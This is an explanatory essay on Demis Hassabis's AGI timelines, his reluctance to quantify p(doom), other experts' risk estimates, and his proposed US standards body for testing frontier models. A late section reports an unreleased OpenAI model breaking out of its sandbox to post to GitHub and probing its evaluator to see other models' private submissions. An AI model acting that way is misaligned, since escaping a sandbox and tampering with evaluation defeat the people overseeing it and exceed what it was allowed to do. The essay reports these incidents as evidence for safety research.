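But Hassabis had said that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving one, and people had posed both problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the search for the exponent goes back to 1969. Hassabis thought AI lacked taste, meaning the judgment to pick the right question or experiment. He said a good experiment splits the possible explanations in two, so the researcher learns something whichever way it turns out (00:39:48). Ideally, twenty such experiments could narrow a million explanations down to one.

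Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something close to this in *TasteVal*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

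*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), is evidence to the contrary. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. That is about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing, and luck could nearly account for the difference. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

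The most likely explanation is feedback. In TasteVal a model runs an experiment, sees the result and can change course, whereas in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, as a researcher does when choosing what to work on for the next three years. The experts' labels are opinions, though, and some of the disagreement may be the experts' mistake. Neither study tested whether a model could come up with a question that a mathematician like Terence Tao would find deep, which was Hassabis's example.

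### How the forecast has moved

In May 2023 Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). That prediction is too vague to mark right or wrong. The 50% figure from July 2025 is much more specific, so later statements can be compared with it.

At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* asked whether he stood by it. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Later in the conversation he described his timelines as "five to 10 years away", which would mean 2031 to 2036. The two answers are inconsistent, though he was probably speaking loosely. That week he also said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

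By spring he sounded more confident. In April he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May he told a Stanford audience that AGI was only a few years away, around 2030 "plus or minus a year", in a conversation McDowell (2026) published in June. 澎湃新闻 gives the Stanford forecast as three to five years, a fair paraphrase, though Hassabis didn't use those words there.

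Then in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the change depends on which figure you start from.

In July 2025, Hassabis estimated a 50% chance of AGI within five years. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the yearly chance p has to satisfy (1 − p)^5 = 0.5, so p is about 13%. Under that assumption, if AGI still hadn't arrived fifteen months later, in October 2026, it would again have a 50% chance of arriving within five years, by October 2031.

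Hassabis may instead have had a date in mind. July 2030 is three years and nine months after October 2026. His forecast of two to three years is nine to twenty-one months shorter than that, so his timeline has shortened on either assumption.

It's harder to say how much more confident he is, because he gave no probability for the new figure. If he now thinks there is a 50% chance within two and a half years, the yearly chance has risen from 13% to about 24%. But even at the old rate there was a 34% chance of AGI within three years, so someone could call that "soon" without having changed their mind.

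His reasons are only partly clear. He said at Stanford that AI agents had become useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had thought were further away were now coming together. 澎湃新闻 also links the October forecast to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. That would be a weaker reason, since a system can be excellent at predicting how drugs bind to proteins and may still be unable to do anything else.

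Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AGI sooner. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or perhaps a little longer. A year earlier he had said two to three years, though only for almost all humans and almost all tasks. Both statements point to 2027 or the start of 2028, so his forecast has stayed about the same while Hassabis's has moved closer to it. Amodei attributed their disagreement to how quickly AI that writes code can speed up the development of better AI. He also said he preferred Hassabis's timelines and wished he had five to ten years.

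### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to do so ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century (01:45:37). He multiplies the two to get a hundredfold change. At Stanford he called this "probably an underestimate".

Hassabis doesn't say how he is measuring impact, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose the Industrial Revolution roughly doubled British income per person over a century. If ten times the impact means ten times that gain, incomes would rise elevenfold in a decade, or about 27% a year. If it means ten doublings, they would double every year and rise about a thousandfold over the decade. Hassabis complained at Stanford that economists keep telling him to look at GDP figures, and either rate would be obvious there.

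## Why does Hassabis call p(doom) non-zero but refuse to give a number?

Hassabis was willing to put a number on when AGI would arrive, but not on the probability that it would end in disaster. When Fridman asked for his p(doom), he said he didn't have one because a number would imply a level of precision that isn't there (01:58:14). He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The second phrase is the stronger claim, since a one-in-a-billion risk is non-zero but negligible.

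Hassabis argued that nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off or how controllable they will be. Some problems may turn out easier than expected and others harder. The technology could lead to cures for every disease, plentiful energy and travel to the stars, or to catastrophe. He concluded that the only sensible approach is "cautious optimism", by which he meant building the technology while putting about ten times as much effort into researching its risks (02:00:00).

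Uncertainty and high stakes could equally justify stopping, so Hassabis's conclusion needs another premise. He supplies it when he says he would be really worried for humanity if nothing like AI were coming, given climate change, ageing and limited resources. He therefore thinks delay would do harm too. But extinction is permanent, whereas later generations would still get the cures if AI arrived ten years late.

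Hassabis was talking about risk from AI, which for him includes people using AI to do harm as well as an AI takeover. Taken literally, Fridman's question would also cover a nuclear war unrelated to AI, and "non-zero" would then be barely worth saying.

### Bad actors and loss of control

Fridman asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis said the two operate over different timescales and matter equally (02:00:45). Individuals or rogue states could use a general-purpose technology to do harm. And as systems become more autonomous and get closer to AGI, their developers have to make sure the systems stay within their guardrails and under human control.

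Preventing the first problem, misuse by bad actors, conflicts with Hassabis's strong support for open science. DeepMind shared AlphaFold with researchers around the world, but once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back from people who misuse it. Hassabis wanted good actors to have as much access as possible and bad actors to have none, and said he had not heard a clear solution.

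He suggested that AI could give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, provided the monitoring AI was reliable (02:02:14). This defence against bad actors may therefore depend on solving the control problem first.

He has since become more specific about the dangers. In December 2025 he said that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not with very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). By July 2026 he was calling AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have those cyber abilities and pose worse biological and nuclear threats. He added that the big labs' future closed models would be dangerous too.

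### Does anyone need a number?

Others share Hassabis's refusal to give a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise, and that no established field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Lila Ibrahim, a senior colleague of Hassabis at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the risk was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

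But nobody has a track record of predicting AGI either, and Hassabis gave that a 50% chance by 2030. He could reply that a forecast of AGI can at least draw on trends in computing power and test scores. That's a reason to be less sure about doom than about AGI, but he could have expressed that uncertainty with a wide range, such as 1% to 30%, without implying much precision.

A rough range would be useful because some decisions depend on it. Suppose that slowing AI development would cut the risk by a fifth but sacrifice 1% of everything at stake. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. At a risk of 1%, the world would gain 0.2% and lose 1%, while at 25% it would gain 5% for the same loss. Hassabis's answer is compatible with both risks, so a government can't use it to decide whether to slow down.

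The 1% is invented but not absurd. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about that many people die. This counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a lower threshold, because extinction would prevent them from ever being born.

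His own recommendation, more safety research, requires much less. Suppose the extra research would cost 0.01% of what is at stake and cut the risk by a fiftieth. It would then be worth doing if the risk were above 0.5%, and "probably non-negligible" may imply a risk that high. His answer therefore supports his call for research fairly well, but leaves open whether cautious optimism is better than a slowdown.

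The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes an argument that doesn't require an overall figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives, whether the risk fell from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But somebody still has to estimate the reduction, which is probably as hard as estimating p(doom). The same is true of the "fifth" in the slowdown example.

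### Other people's estimates

Plenty of people have been less reluctant than Hassabis:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Royle.
- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans in the next decade.
- Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).
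- Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and said he hated the term p(doom), according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
- AI researchers who answered a large 2023 survey gave a median of 5% for something like human extinction, or 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.
- In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

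These figures don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people survive. Hinton's estimate covers thirty years and Turner's covers ten. If the yearly risk stayed constant, Turner's one in three would grow to about 70% over thirty years, and Hubinger's 10% to about 27%. That would make Turner several times as pessimistic as Hinton, rather than about twice. But a constant rate is doubtful, since the danger may be concentrated in the few years after AGI arrives.

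The details of these estimates also get lost easily. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's figure is not based on data, but she restates his time frame of "within the next decade" as "by 2030" a few lines after quoting it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asks which outcomes would count as "similarly bad".

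The 2023 survey contains some of the best evidence for Hassabis's complaint about precision. The 10% median came from a question about humans failing to control AI and so suffering extinction or something like it. Other respondents were asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5%, even though the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. The two groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy suggests the wording mattered a lot.

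Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' concern that speculation about extinction distracts from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The 59 people in the 2026 survey are an even more selected group, since many chose their careers because they thought the risk was large.

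All this makes any single figure hard to trust, but the survey of researchers is still relevant to the slowdown example. Its 5% median is the break-even point, so the respondents would split about evenly on whether to accept that slowdown.

### From a CERN for AI to an American standards body

Hassabis's statements about p(doom) have hardly changed. On the podcast *Hard Fork* in February 2024, he said the risk was non-zero but that putting a probability on it was nonsense, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He argued then that the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun showed that nobody knew. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarises his December 2025 answer in almost the same terms, and adds that a non-zero risk demands significant resources.

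His ideas about what governments should do have changed more. He told Fridman he hoped the last steps to AGI would look like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run together, rather than the Manhattan Project (01:56:27). The best researchers would finish the work carefully before anyone deployed it. He also thought the United States and China might need to agree on some basic standards, though he admitted that the geopolitical climate made cooperation difficult. He had told Axios (2025) in February that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them.

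At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years" from the real world, according to the World Economic Forum. At the same meeting, Hassabis asked only for minimum safety standards for deployment and perhaps a slightly slower pace.

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a US standards body for AI. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding. At first they would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests, so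 that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass to reach the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

The tests are a practical way to act without a p(doom) number, because measuring what a model can do is much easier than measuring the chance of catastrophe. Someone still has to decide how dangerous an ability must be to justify blocking a model or slowing everyone down, which requires a rough view of the risk.

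Kellerman, in *AI*, notes that the plan is entirely American and thinks Hassabis judged it better to start in one country than not at all. The essay presents the plan as a starting point for shared international standards. China, however, had called for a global organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The plan also gives foreign labs little reason to cooperate if they don't want American customers.

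Hassabis's rivals favoured other kinds of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, like the civil aviation regulator, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Hassabis's version had support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and even from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology. But FINRA is an awkward model. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. A body that depends on Google's money might be just as lenient with Google. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan needed a precise route from voluntary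 to mandatory testing. The essay gives a condition for that change but doesn't set a date or specify who decides when the condition has been met.

In October, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that wrong regulation is worse than none, and that laws passed before people understand the technology well enough will almost certainly be wrong, 澎湃新闻 reported. This doesn't flatly contradict the July plan, which makes the tests compulsory only after they have been shown to work. But he also wrote in July that progress was outpacing understanding. If that continues, a government that waits to understand AI may regulate it too late. On 1 December he backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for humans to keep control of AI, and said human oversight and regularly updated safety standards were essential, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

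### Ten times more research, and Google DeepMind's record

Hassabis didn't explain where his "10 times" came from. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. Ten times as many would have been about a fifth of the articles. The estimate is old and leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, but it makes the request look ambitious but not ridiculous. Hassabis didn't tell Fridman how much Google DeepMind spent on safety.

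The lab's Frontier Safety Framework, like his proposed standards body, relies on measuring what models can do. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind tests whether its models are approaching these levels, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards and better security against theft. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and addressed models that might interfere with people's attempts to change them or shut them down. These rules are sensible, but Google chooses the levels, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

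Outsiders have been lukewarm about Google DeepMind's safety record. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave the company a C– in its safety index in July 2025 and a C that December. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep AGI under control. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model's testing and limits. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, though Google said it was meeting its commitments. Hassabis's essay now lists publishing model cards among the practices every leading lab should follow.

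OpenAI, one of Google's rivals, has already seen a small version of the control problem Hassabis described to Fridman, in which an autonomous system doesn't stick to what people want it to do. In July 2026, Kahn reported that OpenAI had paused deployment of an unreleased model after it found ways around several safeguards during internal testing. In one case, the model had conflicting instructions, including one to post a result to GitHub, a code-sharing website, although its sandbox blocked access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. In another case, it looked for a way into the software evaluating it so that it could see other models' private submissions. These incidents are far from a permanent escape and can't show how Google's own models would behave, but they do support Hassabis's call for more research.

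### Warning about a race while running in it

Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He also helps set the pace of that competition. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* credits him with pushing OpenAI into declaring a "code red". At Davos he said Google DeepMind was getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly", but later in the same conversation he said a slower pace might be good.

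Some of his former employees want more than that. Turner has urged the leading companies to slow their largest training runs. In September 2026, a former Google DeepMind employee also warned that time could be running out to stop AI from killing everyone, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

Hassabis doesn't deny the charge. In his essay, he describes the field as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and says it isn't giving itself the time it needs. He replies that slowing down requires coordination, a point he repeated at Davos and built into the standards body. Amodei, also at Davos, argued more bluntly that no lab can simply slow down while geopolitical adversaries build the same technology at a similar speed.

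This argument has a lot of merit. If Google DeepMind stopped alone, its competitors would carry on, and the industry would lose a leader who at least wants outside testing. But every lab can make the same argument while continuing to race. The argument also applies only to the pace of development. Google doesn't need anyone's agreement to publish a model card on the day it releases a model, or to say how much it spends on safety research.
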